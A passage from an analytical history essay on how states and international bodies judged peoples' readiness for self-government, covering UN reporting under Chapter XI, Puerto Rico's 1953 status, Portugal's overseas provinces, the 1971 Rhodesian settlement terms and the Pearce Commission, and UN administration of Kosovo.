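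A state could therefore try to stop reporting on a territory by announcing that it already governed itself. Colonial powers now gained from two opposite verdicts. They kept a territory by telling its nationalists that they were not ready for self-rule, and they kept the United Nations out by telling it that the same people were already self-governing. With the second claim, the ruler escapes scrutiny and may keep most of its control, even though the claim seems to go against its interest.

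### From a voluntary list to a claim of competence

In 1946 the Secretary-General asked members which territories they would report on, and the colonial powers named them voluntarily. According to Cosgrove's *The American Anti-Colonial Tradition and International Accountability for Dependent Peoples* (1990), the United States reported first, and its list included Alaska, Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States interpreted Chapter XI as covering any territory without "the same measure of self-government as a metropolitan area", meaning the governing country. By 1951, however, it held that the administering power should determine a territory's status.

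In 1948 the UN General Assembly asked to be told of the constitutional changes behind any decision to stop reporting on a territory. It then spent several years, over the opposition of Western states, on a list of factors for judging whether such changes made a territory self-governing. It adopted the list on 27 November 1953 as resolution 742, *Factors which should be taken into account in deciding whether a Territory...* The first part describes independence, with signs such as the power to make treaties. The rest covers territories that keep a link with another state. Its factors include whether the people freely chose the link, whether independence was among the choices, whether they can change their minds later, and whether their "political advancement" is sufficient for them to make an informed decision about their future.

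The resolution does not specify how many factors a territory must satisfy. Mexico's representative, who had sponsored the main amendments, described the factors as lists of considerations for a debate. They were more detailed than the "stable government" that Congress had required of the Philippines, but they left an assessor nearly as much discretion. The more important change was that the Assembly claimed the job of assessor. Paragraph 3 recommended the factors as a guide so that "a decision may be taken by the General Assembly" on whether reports should continue.

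### Domestic jurisdiction and local knowledge

The administering powers relied on Article 2(7) of the Charter, which bars the United Nations from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. In 1945 they had insisted on calling Chapter XI a declaration, to show that they were stating principles and not accepting supervision. At the UN General Assembly's *459th Plenary Meeting* (1953), which adopted the factors, the Belgian representative said the resolution would deprive member states of sovereignty they had not relinquished.

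Their critics answered that a declaration inside a treaty is as binding as the rest of the treaty. Hans Kelsen, a leading scholar of international law, had pointed out in 1950 that Article 10 allowed the Assembly to discuss and make recommendations on anything within the scope of the Charter. He thought that treating colonies as a domestic matter would make Chapter XI illusory. This is persuasive, because a duty means little if the party that owes it can end it by declaring it met. But a power to discuss and recommend is not obviously a power to decide, so Kelsen's argument did not fully support the Assembly's claims.

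The administering powers also had local knowledge, which Van Rees had thought decisive in the case of Iraq. They knew how a constitution worked in practice, while the Assembly had mainly the documents they sent. That was a fair reason to doubt the Assembly's verdicts, but the same powers had helped to keep it uninformed. Britain supplied no political information until 1961. In 1954 the Assembly proposed sending missions, with the administering power's agreement, to territories that were about to choose their future. The United States joined the European powers in opposing this, and the first mission did not go until 1965.

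Belgium also accused its critics of having a stake. It argued that Chapter XI should protect every indigenous people that did not govern itself, including those in the forests of independent American and Asian states. The Belgian representative said that the text did not mention colonies and that many of these peoples lived under special legal regimes, "just like the peoples of colonies". Belgium ruled the Congo and plainly wanted to embarrass its accusers, but many of the states that voted to scrutinise other countries' territories did have indigenous populations that they did not want the United Nations to discuss. The argument annoyed these states so much that in 1955 the Dutch asked Britain to persuade Belgium not to make a radical speech.

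### Puerto Rico in 1953

The United States had taken Puerto Rico from Spain in 1898, along with the Philippines. Puerto Ricans became American citizens in 1917, and a 1947 law first let them elect their governor. In 1950 Congress offered to let them write a constitution. They accepted in one referendum and approved the draft in another. Congress then deleted a section on rights to food, housing, work and medical care, and barred any amendment that would restore it. The Commonwealth of Puerto Rico came into being on 25 July 1952.

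The following January the United States told the United Nations that it "has decided" to stop reporting, in a note that the U.S. State Department later published. In March the U.S. representative, Lodge, sent the constitution, a memorandum and a letter in which Governor Luis Muñoz Marín asked for the reports to end. The elected governor's request was better evidence than any statement by the United States, but Muñoz had led the campaign for the new status, so he too was judging his own work.

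Puerto Rican parties that disagreed with him asked to speak to the Assembly's Fourth Committee, which dealt with colonies, but the committee refused. Liberia's representative said that this left only the American statement to go on. He did not believe that Puerto Rico had a full measure of self-government, yet he voted for the American position out of "mutual respect and consideration". India proposed that six members study the question for a year, but Wadsworth, the deputy American representative, reported that the committee rejected this by 34 votes to 18. According to a telegram in the U.S. State Department's files, the American delegation had also asked Washington to approach the president or foreign minister of Honduras, whose delegate had criticised the new status. Honduras still voted against the United States the next day.

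The committee accepted the American claim by 22 votes to 18, with 19 abstentions. The United States itself abstained because the committee had added a clause asserting that the Assembly had the authority to decide such questions. Bolton (1953), in *Press Release No. 1808*, rightly complained that this stopped delegations from voting on the merits alone. Belgium agreed that Puerto Rico governed itself but would not vote for the resolution, because it denied that the Assembly could judge the matter. The totals therefore don't reliably show how many governments thought Puerto Rico was self-governing.

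On 27 November the full Assembly accepted the American claim in resolution 748, *Cessation of the transmission of information under Article 73 e* in respect of Puerto Rico. The UN General Assembly's voting record shows 26 in favour, 16 against and 18 abstaining. Before the vote, Australia, Britain and New Zealand had argued for a two-thirds majority, but Mexico had already persuaded the Assembly that a simple majority was enough. The factors, which the critics wanted, and the Puerto Rico resolution each fell two votes short of two-thirds of those voting. Both passed only because the Assembly had accepted Mexico's position, although Mexico had opposed the American claim in committee.

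The Assembly adopted the factors and judged Puerto Rico at the same meeting, so it is fair to compare the two.

| Factor in resolution 742 | Puerto Rico in 1953 |
|---|---|
| The people freely express their opinion on the status | Met: voters approved it in referendums |
| They can choose between several possibilities, including independence | Not met: the ballots offered only yes or no |
| They can change the status later by democratic means | Doubtful: a change needed American agreement |
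| No other state interferes in internal government | Mostly met, though Congress had edited the constitution |
| They have equal representation in the central legislature | Not met: their one delegate in Congress had no vote |

President Eisenhower tried to remove the doubt about later changes. Lodge told the Assembly that if Puerto Rico's legislature ever asked for independence, the president would immediately recommend that Congress grant it. In principle, this let Puerto Rico decide for itself when it was ready. But Congress could refuse, and Muñoz's party, which no longer wanted independence, controlled the legislature.

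Costa Rica's representative made the best case for accepting the claim. Puerto Ricans had voted freely, he said, and it would be illogical for the Assembly to tell them that self-determination required some other choice. Guatemala's representative answered that the Assembly had to decide only whether Puerto Ricans had a full measure of self-government, not whether it approved of what they wanted. He thought they depended too much on the United States to be fully self-governing. Guatemala had the better reading of Article 73(e), because people can freely choose a status that leaves another country with considerable power over them, and reports on how that country uses its power may still be useful.

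### The claim before the Supreme Court

In 2016 the US Supreme Court had to decide where Puerto Rico's power to prosecute crimes came from. Luis Sánchez Valle had sold a gun to an undercover police officer, and both Puerto Rico and the federal government charged him. The US constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same offence unless the prosecutions come from separate sovereigns. Kagan (2016), writing for the majority in *Puerto Rico v. Sanchez Valle*, concluded that these prosecutions did not, because Congress was the ultimate source of Puerto Rico's power. Congress had authorised and amended Puerto Rico's constitution, and the people's vote could not have made it law without Congress's approval.

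In *Puerto Rico v. Sanchez Valle*, the Supreme Court did not find that the United States had misled the United Nations in 1953. Kagan wrote that the Court's test "overtly disregards common indicia of sovereignty", including how far a government runs its own affairs. If the test had measured self-government, she added, Puerto Rico would have passed. Breyer (2016), in his dissent, pointed out that the independence of the Philippines also came from an act of Congress, and nobody doubts that the Philippines is sovereign.

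The government's own brief in the Sánchez Valle case is more damaging. In a 1953 memorandum, the government had told the United Nations that Congress had agreed to Puerto Rico's "freedom from control or interference by the Congress" in internal government. In the brief, it argued that "as a constitutional matter, Puerto Rico remains a territory subject to Congress's authority", as quoted by PR51st, a website that campaigns for statehood. The government added that Congress had shown no intention of revoking the island's autonomy, but the memorandum had not described an autonomy that Congress could revoke. According to SCOTUSblog, the government also disowned earlier Justice Department arguments that Puerto Rico was sovereign for this purpose.

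The governor, Alejandro García Padilla, complained to the United Nations that Puerto Rico should go back on the list. Three weeks after the judgment, Congress created a board, chosen by the president, that could overrule Puerto Rico's elected government on its budget. Congress did this because the island was nearly bankrupt, but it is hard to call a government under such a board free from interference. The 1953 claim was roughly accurate about how Puerto Rico was governed at the time, but wrong about how secure that arrangement was.

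Breyer cited resolution 748 as evidence that Puerto Rico had gained a new status. The resolution is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Assembly based its opinion on "the documentation provided", which came from the United States. An assessor's claim gains authority when an international body repeats it, even without checking it.

### Portugal's overseas provinces

Portugal renamed its colonies "overseas provinces" in 1951. When it joined the United Nations in 1955, it told the Secretary-General that it had no territories to report on. Spain took the same position on its African provinces. Unlike the United States, Portugal did not cite a referendum or an elected governor. It was a dictatorship without free elections even in Lisbon, so making Angola legally part of Portugal could not give Angolans self-government.

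The claim showed that a state could leave its territories off a voluntary list. The Assembly had never declared a territory non-self-governing against the wishes of the state that governed it, and it wanted principles to follow before it did so. In 1959 it asked India, Mexico, Morocco, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States to draft them. The six states agreed on twelve principles, which the Assembly adopted as resolution 1541 on 15 December 1960. Portugal and South Africa voted against the resolution.

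The principles reversed the burden of proof. If a territory was geographically separate from the state that ran it, and its people were ethnically or culturally distinct, the Assembly would presume that the state had to report on it, whatever the territory was called. The state could try to rebut this by showing that it had not arbitrarily placed the territory in a subordinate position.

On the same day, the Assembly itself listed nine Portuguese territories, by 68 votes to 6. The Assembly was not neutral. Spain had promised to report on some of its territories, apparently after anti-colonial states assured it they would leave the Canary Islands alone. The first principle also limited Chapter XI to territories "of the colonial type" in 1945, which excluded the indigenous peoples Belgium had cited. These bargains affected which cases the Assembly took up, but they do not make Portugal's claim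 about Angola more plausible.

The Assembly was right, but that gave it no power over Portugal. In 1972 the United Nations still lacked reports on territories it had listed in December 1960. By then Portugal had been fighting independence movements in Africa for over a decade. Army officers tired of the wars overthrew the government in April 1974, and by the end of 1975 all of Portugal's African territories were independent. Portugal fits Ritsher's claim about violence much better than the Philippines does.

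### A test only for staying

Resolution 1541 recognised three ways for a territory to reach full self-government: independence, free association with another state, and integration into one. Hillebrink cites the legal scholar Rigo Sureda, who observed that the Assembly required some political advancement and democratic government for association and integration, but not for independence. This seems backwards at first, because running a country is harder than remaining attached to one.

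The difference makes sense given the ruler's stake in the outcome. When a people chooses association or integration, the ruler has grounds to keep its bases or its influence, and it has often run the schools, the newspapers and the vote. Outsiders should therefore check that result most carefully. The ruler usually loses something when a territory becomes independent, so there is less reason to suspect that it arranged the outcome, although Britain's departure from Iraq shows that this is not always so.

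The six drafters of the principles had said only that United Nations supervision of a move to integration might sometimes be desirable. Tunisia and Togo proposed an amendment allowing the United Nations to supervise any such move "when it deems it necessary". The amendment passed by 38 votes to 24, and most of the administering powers then abstained on the principles, which some of them had helped to write. They largely accepted the standard by then but still objected to letting the Assembly decide when to check whether it had been met.

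New Zealand used the principles when the Cook Islands, a small Pacific territory, chose free association in 1965, and that year's mission went there. Britain, by contrast, stopped reporting on six Caribbean territories by declaring that they had a full measure of self-government as Associated States. The principles could guide a government that wanted outside approval, but any government could still declare its own territories self-governing without it.

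### Abolishing the test

Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, dealt with readiness more directly. The Assembly passed it without a vote against on 14 December 1960, a day before adopting those principles. In paragraph 3, the Assembly declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". This rejected the kind of condition Lodge had set in 1953, when he said that the United States favoured freedom for all peoples whenever "internal or external pressures" would not endanger it. According to Cosgrove, the United States abstained from the vote on the resolution under British pressure.

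Most remedies for a biased assessor try to find a better assessor or give the existing one better evidence. Paragraph 3 instead removes the question of readiness, as a binding date does, but without setting a date. Nobody has to work out whether the ruler is sincere. Paragraph 5 calls for the transfer of all powers "without any conditions or reservations", so even honest fears do not justify delay, although the word "pretext" in paragraph 3 might suggest that they could. This rule is sensible if outsiders cannot tell honest fears from convenient ones, which is often the case.

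Somebody still has to judge which territories are colonies, the point disputed with Portugal, and what their people want. Paragraph 6 also condemns any attempt to break up a country's territory. A minority in the position of Iraq's Kurds would therefore get independence as part of the whole territory, whether or not it trusted the majority.

The main objection to the rule is that it prevents wrongful delay by allowing any amount of premature release. In the earlier model of a hundred wards, releasing all of them at once did more harm than releasing none. Supporters can reply that the model does not count the wrong of ruling people against their will, which Nyerere illustrated with the stolen jacket.

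The Congo was the obvious case of premature independence in 1960. Belgium had trained fewer than thirty Congolese university graduates when it left on 30 June. The army mutinied within a week, and the province of Katanga seceded soon after. Critics of rapid independence were right to point to the collapse, as were critics of Belgium who pointed to the shortage of graduates. Paragraph 3 of the declaration is more useful against a ruler's failure to train people than against the collapse that can follow early independence. The declaration called for immediate steps, which left rulers much less time for training than a fixed date like Somaliland's.

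In *Quasi-States* (1990), the political scientist Robert Jackson argued that decolonisation on these terms created states with a legal right to independence but little ability to govern. In his view, international recognition then protected governments that did not protect their own people. The change he described was real, but a few more years of colonial rule would probably not have fixed the problems that caused many of these governments to fail.

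Outsiders also lost the chance to bargain that the League had with Iraq. Under paragraph 3 they did not vote on a territory's independence, but they still voted on whether it could join the United Nations. Article 4 of the Charter requires the organisation to judge a new member able to carry out its obligations. The Assembly admitted the Congo on 20 September 1960, six days after the head of its army had seized power.

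## Rhodesia, 1969–1972: voting qualifications set by the rulers and a commission that asked the ruled

Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, had governed itself since 1923 in the sense that Britain left most internal affairs to local voters, nearly all of them white. Britain cited this autonomy to deny that it owed the United Nations reports on the colony, but in 1962 the General Assembly declared the territory non-self-governing. In 1971 some 249,000 Europeans still governed 5.2 million Africans.

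White politicians in Rhodesia rarely had to announce that Africans were unready for self-rule, because they had written a test of readiness into the voting rules. Under a qualified franchise, adults may vote only if they have enough income, property or schooling. Each person qualifies individually, and a group gains power as more of its members qualify. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Racial Discrimination and Repression in Southern Rhodesia* (1976), the early rules mainly required a salary of £100 a year and the ability to write fifty words of English from dictation. The jurists also record that in 1904 the settlers' administration raised its tax on African huts to £1, or one to three months of a labourer's earnings. A labourer therefore earned about £4 to £12 a year, and the required salary was eight to twenty-five times that. The tax was meant to make Africans leave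 their own farms and take such jobs.

A qualified franchise has advantages over a condition like "stable government". Anyone can read the standard in advance, and even a hostile registrar has to accept a payslip as proof of income. Mill thought voters should be able to read, write and do simple arithmetic. But he added that justice required society to put those skills within everyone's reach, and in Rhodesia the people who set the test also controlled the schools.

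### A share of income tax

In November 1965 the government of Ian Smith, whose Rhodesian Front party represented the white electorate, declared independence without Britain's agreement. Britain had refused to grant independence without guarantees of progress towards majority rule. It responded with economic sanctions, and the United Nations later imposed its own. British governments offered to recognise Rhodesia's independence on terms that met five principles. The first was unimpeded progress to majority rule, and the fifth was that the terms be acceptable to the people of Rhodesia as a whole.

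The 1969 constitution introduced by Ian Smith's government gave Africans 16 of the 66 seats in the House of Assembly. African voters elected eight of these members, and chiefs, headmen and councillors chose the other eight. Africans could gain more seats only as their share of the country's income tax rose, and they could never have more than 50, the number reserved for everyone else. *The UK and Rhodesia*, a CIA memorandum of November 1971, judged that Africans were unlikely to reach an equal number of seats in less than 200 years, even if their incomes rose quickly. Denis Healey, who spoke for the Labour opposition, told the House of Commons that Smith's own estimate was 500 years.

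Shamuyarira's *Rhodesia after the Pearce Commission Report, 1972* gives figures that help to explain why African representation would take so long. Africans earned 206 million Rhodesian dollars (R$) in 1969, about 41 per cent of the total, and everyone else earned R$296 million. But that came to R$40 a head for Africans and R$1,200 for the rest, and few people on African wages earned enough to pay income tax. The white majority in parliament also controlled the tax rules. Sir Alec Douglas-Home, the British foreign secretary, later pointed out that it could change the basis of the calculation in any annual Finance Bill. Exempting more low-paid workers from tax, for example, would have helped them financially but delayed African representation.

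### The terms of November 1971

Douglas-Home and Smith agreed new terms on 24 November 1971, which Hansard (1971) prints in full. The terms dropped the tax formula and the ban on going beyond parity. They created a second list of African voters, the higher roll, with the same qualifications as the European roll, and made the existing African list, the lower roll, easier to join.

| Route to the vote | African lower roll | African higher roll |
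|---|---|---|
| Income alone, over two years | R$50 a month | R$150 a month |
| Property alone | R$1,100 | R$3,600 |
| Schooling with income or property | Two years of secondary school, with R$25 a month or R$600 of property | Four years of secondary school, with R$100 a month or R$2,400 of property |
| Other routes | Easier terms for people over 30; heads of villages with at least 20 families; a voter's first wife, if she has any schooling that his route requires | A voter's first wife, if she has any schooling that his route requires |

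The lower roll would elect eight members however many people joined it, so only the higher roll could bring Africans more seats. Africans would gain two seats each time the number of voters on the higher roll rose by the equivalent of 6 per cent of the European roll. Higher-roll voters would fill the first pair, and chiefs, headmen and councillors would fill the second, with the two groups alternating after that. There were about 90,000 European voters, so each pair of seats required some 5,400 more qualified Africans. Seventeen steps would produce parity, at 50 seats each. A referendum among African voters and a commission of inquiry would follow, and finally both races together would elect ten more members, through which Africans could win a majority.

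Using the same qualifications for both races was fairer than the tax formula, but Europeans kept 50 seats however few of them qualified, so only Africans needed large numbers of voters to qualify.

### Who decided how many would pass

The Rhodesian government had a great deal of control over each of the three qualifications. Healey exaggerated that control when he told the Commons on 1 December 1971 that the improvement of African incomes and education was "entirely in the hands of the Rhodesian Front Government". Wages also depended on foreign investment and world prices, and Britain had offered up to £5 million a year for ten years for African development, with Rhodesia adding money of its own.

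The schooling route to the higher voting roll required four years of secondary education. *The proposals for a Settlement in Rhodesia*, a leaflet from Britain's Anti-Apartheid Movement, described a practical course, introduced in 1966, that lasted only two years. The leaflet said the course would take three-quarters of African secondary pupils by 1976. Claire Palley, a professor at Queen's University in Belfast, notes in *Rhodesia* (1972) that the academic secondary schools planned only 1,212 new places in 1971. She also quotes Smith as saying that Rhodesia did not educate its people "for the purpose of assisting them to acquire the vote".

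Discrimination at work kept many educated Africans below the income requirement. The leaflet put an African schoolteacher's pay at R$579 a year, less than half of the R$1,200 that even someone with four years of secondary school had to earn to qualify. Palley cites an advertisement for a nurse to run clinics for Africans at R$2,016 a year or more. That salary alone would have qualified an African nurse for the higher roll, but applicants had to be European. African doctors and lawyers could not practise freely in European areas unless Europeans employed them.

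Most rural Africans could not use the property route either, because they farmed communal land they did not own individually. The Land Tenure Act of 1969 also kept them from buying land in the European half of the country. Douglas-Home defended the principle of reserving land for Africans, arguing that Europeans would buy all the good farms in a free market. He was probably right, but the same protection left African farmers with nothing to count towards the R$3,600.

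White immigration would raise the number of Africans required for each pair of seats by 600 for every 10,000 new European voters. Healey said that 12,000 white immigrants had arrived in 1970 and that nearly all would have gone straight on to the European roll. The newcomers would also take skilled jobs that might have qualified Africans for the vote.

### When would majority rule have come?

The New Zealand Press Association's *Majority rule in 2035* summarised an estimate that Palley published in the Sunday Times that November. She expected parity in 2026 at the earliest and majority rule nine years later, in 2035, once school-leavers had reached voting age and the electoral steps had followed. She assumed that Smith's government and its successors would act in complete good faith, that African schools would produce many more leavers, and that every qualified African would register. She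 also left out the income and property tests, so 2035 was close to a best case. If African education grew by only 5 per cent annually later in the century, majority rule would still be many years away in 2071.

Healey himself estimated that parity would come in 2014 at the earliest. He assumed that the number of Africans completing four years of secondary school would grow by 20 per cent a year for five years and by 10 per cent a year afterwards. Douglas-Home declined to give a date and called such calculations guesswork. The estimates varied widely, but much of the uncertainty was about what the Rhodesian government would choose to do.

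A simple calculation shows how much those choices mattered. The Anti-Apartheid Movement reckoned that 7,460 Africans already qualified for the higher roll, enough for two new seats, although Douglas-Home had promised at least four immediately if Africans registered. Parity required 102 per cent of the European roll (seventeen steps of 6 per cent), so the African roll had to grow 12.3-fold relative to the European one. If the African roll grows at a yearly rate g and the European roll at w, the wait in years is

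ln(12.3) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + w)].

The growth rates below are invented for illustration.

| Yearly growth of the African higher roll | European roll constant | European roll grows 2% | European roll grows 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 years | 33 years | 54 years |
| 5% | 51 years | 87 years | Never |

With a constant European roll, halving the African roll's growth from 10 to 5 per cent adds 25 years. If the European roll also grows by 2 per cent a year, at first only 1,800 more voters, that adds another 35. A government could cause both changes by building fewer secondary schools and admitting more immigrants, without turning away a qualified African. The franchise fixed the standard fairly well, but it left the rulers in control of preparation, another of the five things an assessor can manipulate.

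### The Pearce Commission

The fifth principle required Britain to find out whether Rhodesians accepted these terms. Britain had originally demanded a referendum, according to the CIA, while Smith's government wanted a meeting of chiefs, whom it appointed and paid. The two governments settled on a commission appointed by Britain. Lord Pearce, a judge, chaired it, and one of his three deputies, Sir Glyn Jones, had been the last British governor of Nyasaland, now Malawi. Twenty-one other commissioners, many of them former colonial officials, covered the seven provinces.

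Healey objected that no African would sit on the commission. He also doubted that Africans would trust Pearce, who in 1968 had been the only one of five judges on a British appeal court to side with Smith's government over a detention. These were good reasons to distrust the commission if it reported that Africans accepted the settlement, but they made a finding of rejection more convincing.

The commissioners arrived on 11 January 1972 and spent about two months in the country. They explained the terms in a simplified leaflet and on the radio, held public meetings, and interviewed people privately. Witnesses had immunity for their evidence, and political detainees could speak to the commissioners. Shamuyarira says the Commission took evidence from 6 per cent of the population. He probably means adults, since 6 per cent of everyone would have been more than 300,000 people. The sample was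 large but not random, because many of these people chose to attend, so the commissioners also questioned individuals and groups who they thought were under no pressure. One commissioner interviewed more than 2,000 Africans in factories and other businesses; 93 per cent rejected the terms and 6 per cent accepted them.

The Commission reported in May that most Europeans accepted the terms but most Africans rejected them, so the people as a whole did not find them acceptable. The commissioners in the provinces of Victoria and Matabeleland North could not reach a firm conclusion about their areas.

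The chiefs' national council accepted the terms unanimously when it met the chairman and his deputies in Salisbury (now Harare). When the commissioners met 184 chiefs in their home areas, however, 44 accepted, 87 refused and 53 gave no opinion. Refusals by chiefs on the government's payroll are especially informative because they went against the chiefs' own interest. Palley warns that the chiefs were also under intense pressure from their own people, so refusing may have been safer locally. In one province, two chiefs who were also senators supported the terms privately but did not contradict their people in public. Lord Goodman, who had negotiated for Britain, later said that Smith had assured him the chiefs could deliver the African vote. Luise White's *'Normal Political Activities'* (2012) quotes Goodman's conclusion that "the tribes controlled the chiefs."

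### Intimidation and misunderstanding

The Rhodesian government said that Africans had rejected the terms out of fear. *Rhodesia riots 'intimidation'* (1972), in The Press of New Zealand, describes a 26-page document in which the government accused the African National Council of planning riots to make intimidation easier. The Council, led by Bishop Abel Muzorewa, had formed in December 1971 to oppose the terms. White argues that the banned nationalist parties had created it, though many people thought it was new and spontaneous. A Rhodesian politician also complained that the same men travelled by bus from one meeting to the next and took turns giving evidence.

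The Commission assigned two of its members to examine the charges of intimidation. They found real cases, which they thought were mostly attempts by a majority to force a minority into line. Checks on people who were clearly not under pressure nearly always produced the same answer, No. They also thought a minority could hardly have terrorised a majority within a few weeks in a country with such tight security. They believed there would still have been "a substantial majority against the Proposals" without any intimidation.

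This reasoning is convincing, although Hansard (1972) records Douglas-Home telling the Commons that African organisations had used "very extensive intimidation" and that, according to Pearce, nobody had used any on the Rhodesian government's behalf. But in January the government's police arrested Garfield Todd, a former prime minister who opposed the terms, and his daughter. Shamuyarira reports that police and soldiers shot 31 people dead during the visit. He was a nationalist politician, and his figure may be too high, but anyone who intended to say No in public had reason to be afraid.

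The other charge was that Africans had not understood the question. All the commissioners except those in Matabeleland North thought most of the Africans they met understood the main points well enough to judge them. Most of these people could not have met the income and schooling requirements for the higher roll, so the finding is also evidence against using those requirements to measure political competence.

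Douglas-Home accepted the finding but, according to Hansard, told the Commons in June 1972 that an African National Council leader had not known that African members could block harmful changes to the constitution. One leader's ignorance is weak evidence of what others understood, and the terms had confused British politicians too. When Healey asked in December 1971 whether white members could block the last step to majority rule, Douglas-Home answered "It is complicated, I agree" and promised that a colleague would explain it more clearly.

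### Consent instead of fitness

A commission on fitness for self-rule has to predict how well a people would govern, and it usually depends on the ruler for evidence. The Pearce Commission only had to find out what people thought of a particular offer. The ruler's long experience of the country was not much use for that, and Smith's government was wrong about the chiefs despite having it.

Judging whether people understood the offer brought back some of the risk of a biased assessor, since a commissioner who wanted to discount a No could have called the people who gave it confused. But understanding an offer is a much lower standard than being able to run a country, and the Commission asked whether people who said Yes understood it, as well as those who said No.

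Africans who rejected the proposals gave distrust of the government as their main reason. "We do not reject the Proposals; we reject the Government," one said. Douglas-Home concluded that they objected less to the terms than to the people who would carry them out. This was a sensible objection, since the promise would take decades to fulfil. Smith's government had promised not to seek changes to the main electoral provisions for three years, or until Africans had filled the first two new seats if that came sooner. African members could block later changes, but only if the government kept obeying the constitution, and it had already replaced two constitutions since 1965.

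The consultation was a limited remedy because it came so late. James Callaghan, for the Labour opposition, complained that two governments had settled the terms without Africans and left them only a veto at the end. They could accept the offer or keep the existing regime, but could not choose immediate majority rule. A Yes would therefore have been weak evidence that they approved of the franchise, because it might have meant only that they thought the 1969 constitution was worse. Their No was stronger evidence of disapproval, because it meant giving up the development money and the jobs that the end of sanctions might have brought. Douglas-Home thought that many had expected a better offer later, although British ministers had ruled one out.

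### Britain's stake

Britain also stood to gain from a settlement. CIA analysts estimated that sanctions cost Britain perhaps $100 million a year and achieved almost nothing. The Conservatives had promised at the 1970 election to seek a settlement, and the dispute was damaging Britain's relations with African states. Douglas-Home therefore needed the terms to satisfy the first principle when he gave his assurance that they did. He may have been sincere when he said that the alternative was apartheid and war, and he was right to fear war. But he claimed to have secured unimpeded progress to majority rule and could not say in which decade it would arrive.

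The fifth principle required Britain to put its own judgement to people who did not share its interest in ending the dispute. Douglas-Home accepted their rejection and kept sanctions in place, which is strong evidence that the test was genuine. The Spectator's *Settle Rhodesia* (1972) said it was no secret that the government would still have liked to settle and end sanctions. However, Douglas-Home left the offer open, asked Africans to reconsider and refused to say how Britain would test opinion next time, so the government could choose a different test after losing the first.

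The rejection of the terms prevented Britain from recognising white rule but could not remove Smith. Guerrilla fighting resumed on a larger scale in December 1972, and the war killed at least 20,000 people. Zimbabwe became independent in April 1980, 55 years before Palley's date, after an election in which all adults could vote. Accepting the terms might have saved some of those lives, but the nationalists in exile had not agreed to them and might well have fought anyway.

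No schooling requirement would have kept out Robert Mugabe, who led the government that followed, because he was a former teacher with several university degrees. Yet it was his government that those who had thought Africans unready could point to, since his army killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland in the 1980s.

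## Kosovo, 2002–2012: an international administration that judged its own ward

In June 1999 the United Nations took over the government of Kosovo, a Serbian province of nearly two million people, about 90 per cent of them Albanian. The UN had no settlers there, took no revenue home and had no empire to defend. If colonial assessors were biased only because they profited from their colonies, the UN should have been able to judge Kosovo's readiness for self-rule fairly.

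Serbia abolished Kosovo's autonomy in 1989. In 1998 and 1999 its forces fought Albanian guerrillas and drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians from their homes. They withdrew only after NATO bombed Yugoslavia, the federation that included Serbia, for 78 days. In Resolution 1244, the UN Security Council left Kosovo legally inside Yugoslavia but put the UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) in charge of governing it, with NATO-led troops to keep order. UNMIK was to set up an administration, promote self-government and support a political process to decide the province's final status. The Council set no date for that decision and did not say whether independence was a possible outcome.

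### Eight standards

Michael Steiner, a German diplomat, became head of UNMIK in February 2002. Two months later he gave the Security Council a list of benchmarks that Kosovo would have to reach before talks on its status could begin. Lederer (2002), in *Kosovo UN Chief*, reported that he presented them as an "exit strategy" for the UN. His slogan for the policy was "standards before status". Meeting every standard would allow talks to start, but it carried no promise of independence. Crisis Group, an organisation outside the UN that studies conflicts, had also proposed internal benchmarks that March in *Kosovo Roadmap (II)* (2002), while complaining that nobody had done anything about final status.

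UNMIK's *Standards* lists the eight fields, which officials later divided into 109 goals. Under a 2001 constitutional framework, Kosovo had an elected assembly and government, but UNMIK kept many powers. The table shows who held the main powers needed to meet each standard.

| Standard | Who held the main powers |
|---|---|
| Functioning democratic institutions | The elected institutions, though UNMIK could annul their decisions |
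| Rule of law | UNMIK, which controlled the police and appointed judges |
| Freedom of movement | UNMIK's police and the NATO-led troops |
| Sustainable returns of refugees and the rights of communities | UNMIK and the elected institutions |
| Economy | The elected institutions, but UNMIK controlled customs and privatisation |
| Property rights, including cultural heritage | Mostly UNMIK |
| Dialogue between Pristina, Kosovo's capital, and Belgrade | UNMIK, which ran foreign relations, and Serbia, which had to agree to talk |
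| Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil-emergency body formed from the former guerrillas | UNMIK and the NATO-led troops |

UNMIK also did most of the measuring. In July 2002, Steiner went through the benchmarks one by one in *Address to the Security Council by Michael Steiner* and concluded that "while difficulties remain, substantial progress has also been achieved". The Security Council sent its own mission that December, but it went at Steiner's invitation for five days, and one of its tasks was "to obtain an update on Mr. Steiner's benchmarks" (UN Security Council, 2002). A UN briefing reproduced by ScienceBlog describes a formal review mechanism that began in November 2003 under Steiner's successor, Harri Holkeri. The following month, according to UN News' *Security Council backs set of written standards for Kosovo*, the Council endorsed a ten-page version of the standards and waited for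 Holkeri to finish the plan for carrying them out. The Council said that progress towards the standards would shape its support for a status process, but not how much progress it wanted. The technical assessment of the standards attached to the UN's January 2006 report on Kosovo again came from the head of UNMIK (United Nations, 2006).

As with Humphrys in Geneva, the main witness, Steiner, was the official who ran the territory. Unlike Humphrys, he had also drafted the test.

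### What the UN stood to gain

UNMIK's main stake was in its own record. Knoll explains in *Legitimacy and UN-Administration of Territory* that the UN had kept control of civil administration, police and justice. A finding that Kosovo lacked the rule of law was therefore partly a finding against UNMIK, so its officials had good reason to report improvement.

They had less reason to report success. If Kosovo met the standards, the Security Council would have to take up its status, on which the permanent members could not agree. Russia supported Serbia's claim to the province, while the United States came to favour independence. The most convenient report for everyone in New York was that Kosovo was making progress and had further to go, which is what Steiner said in July 2002. That may well have been true, but UNMIK would probably have said something similar under a wide range of conditions,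 so outsiders could learn little from the report.

The states that paid for UNMIK and supplied the troops also wanted to leave eventually. Cintron, Weine and Agani noted in *Exporting Democracy* that UNMIK had begun to shrink although Kosovo had not met most of the benchmarks. UNMIK's staff still expected a decision on status in 2005. The British in Tanganyika were in a very different position because their careers and land depended on staying.

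Kosovo's Albanian leaders expected to govern an independent state, and every Albanian party campaigned for one. Their claims to be ready deserve the same skepticism as Nyerere's. Serbia had the opposite interest because a finding of unreadiness protected its claim to the territory. RFE/RL (2002) reported that a senior Serbian official expressed alarm at the Security Council in April 2002 about the safety of Kosovo's Serbs. He had a political motive, but many Serbs had fled since 1999, and those who stayed often needed soldiers to protect them and feared that an Albanian government would finish driving Serbs out.

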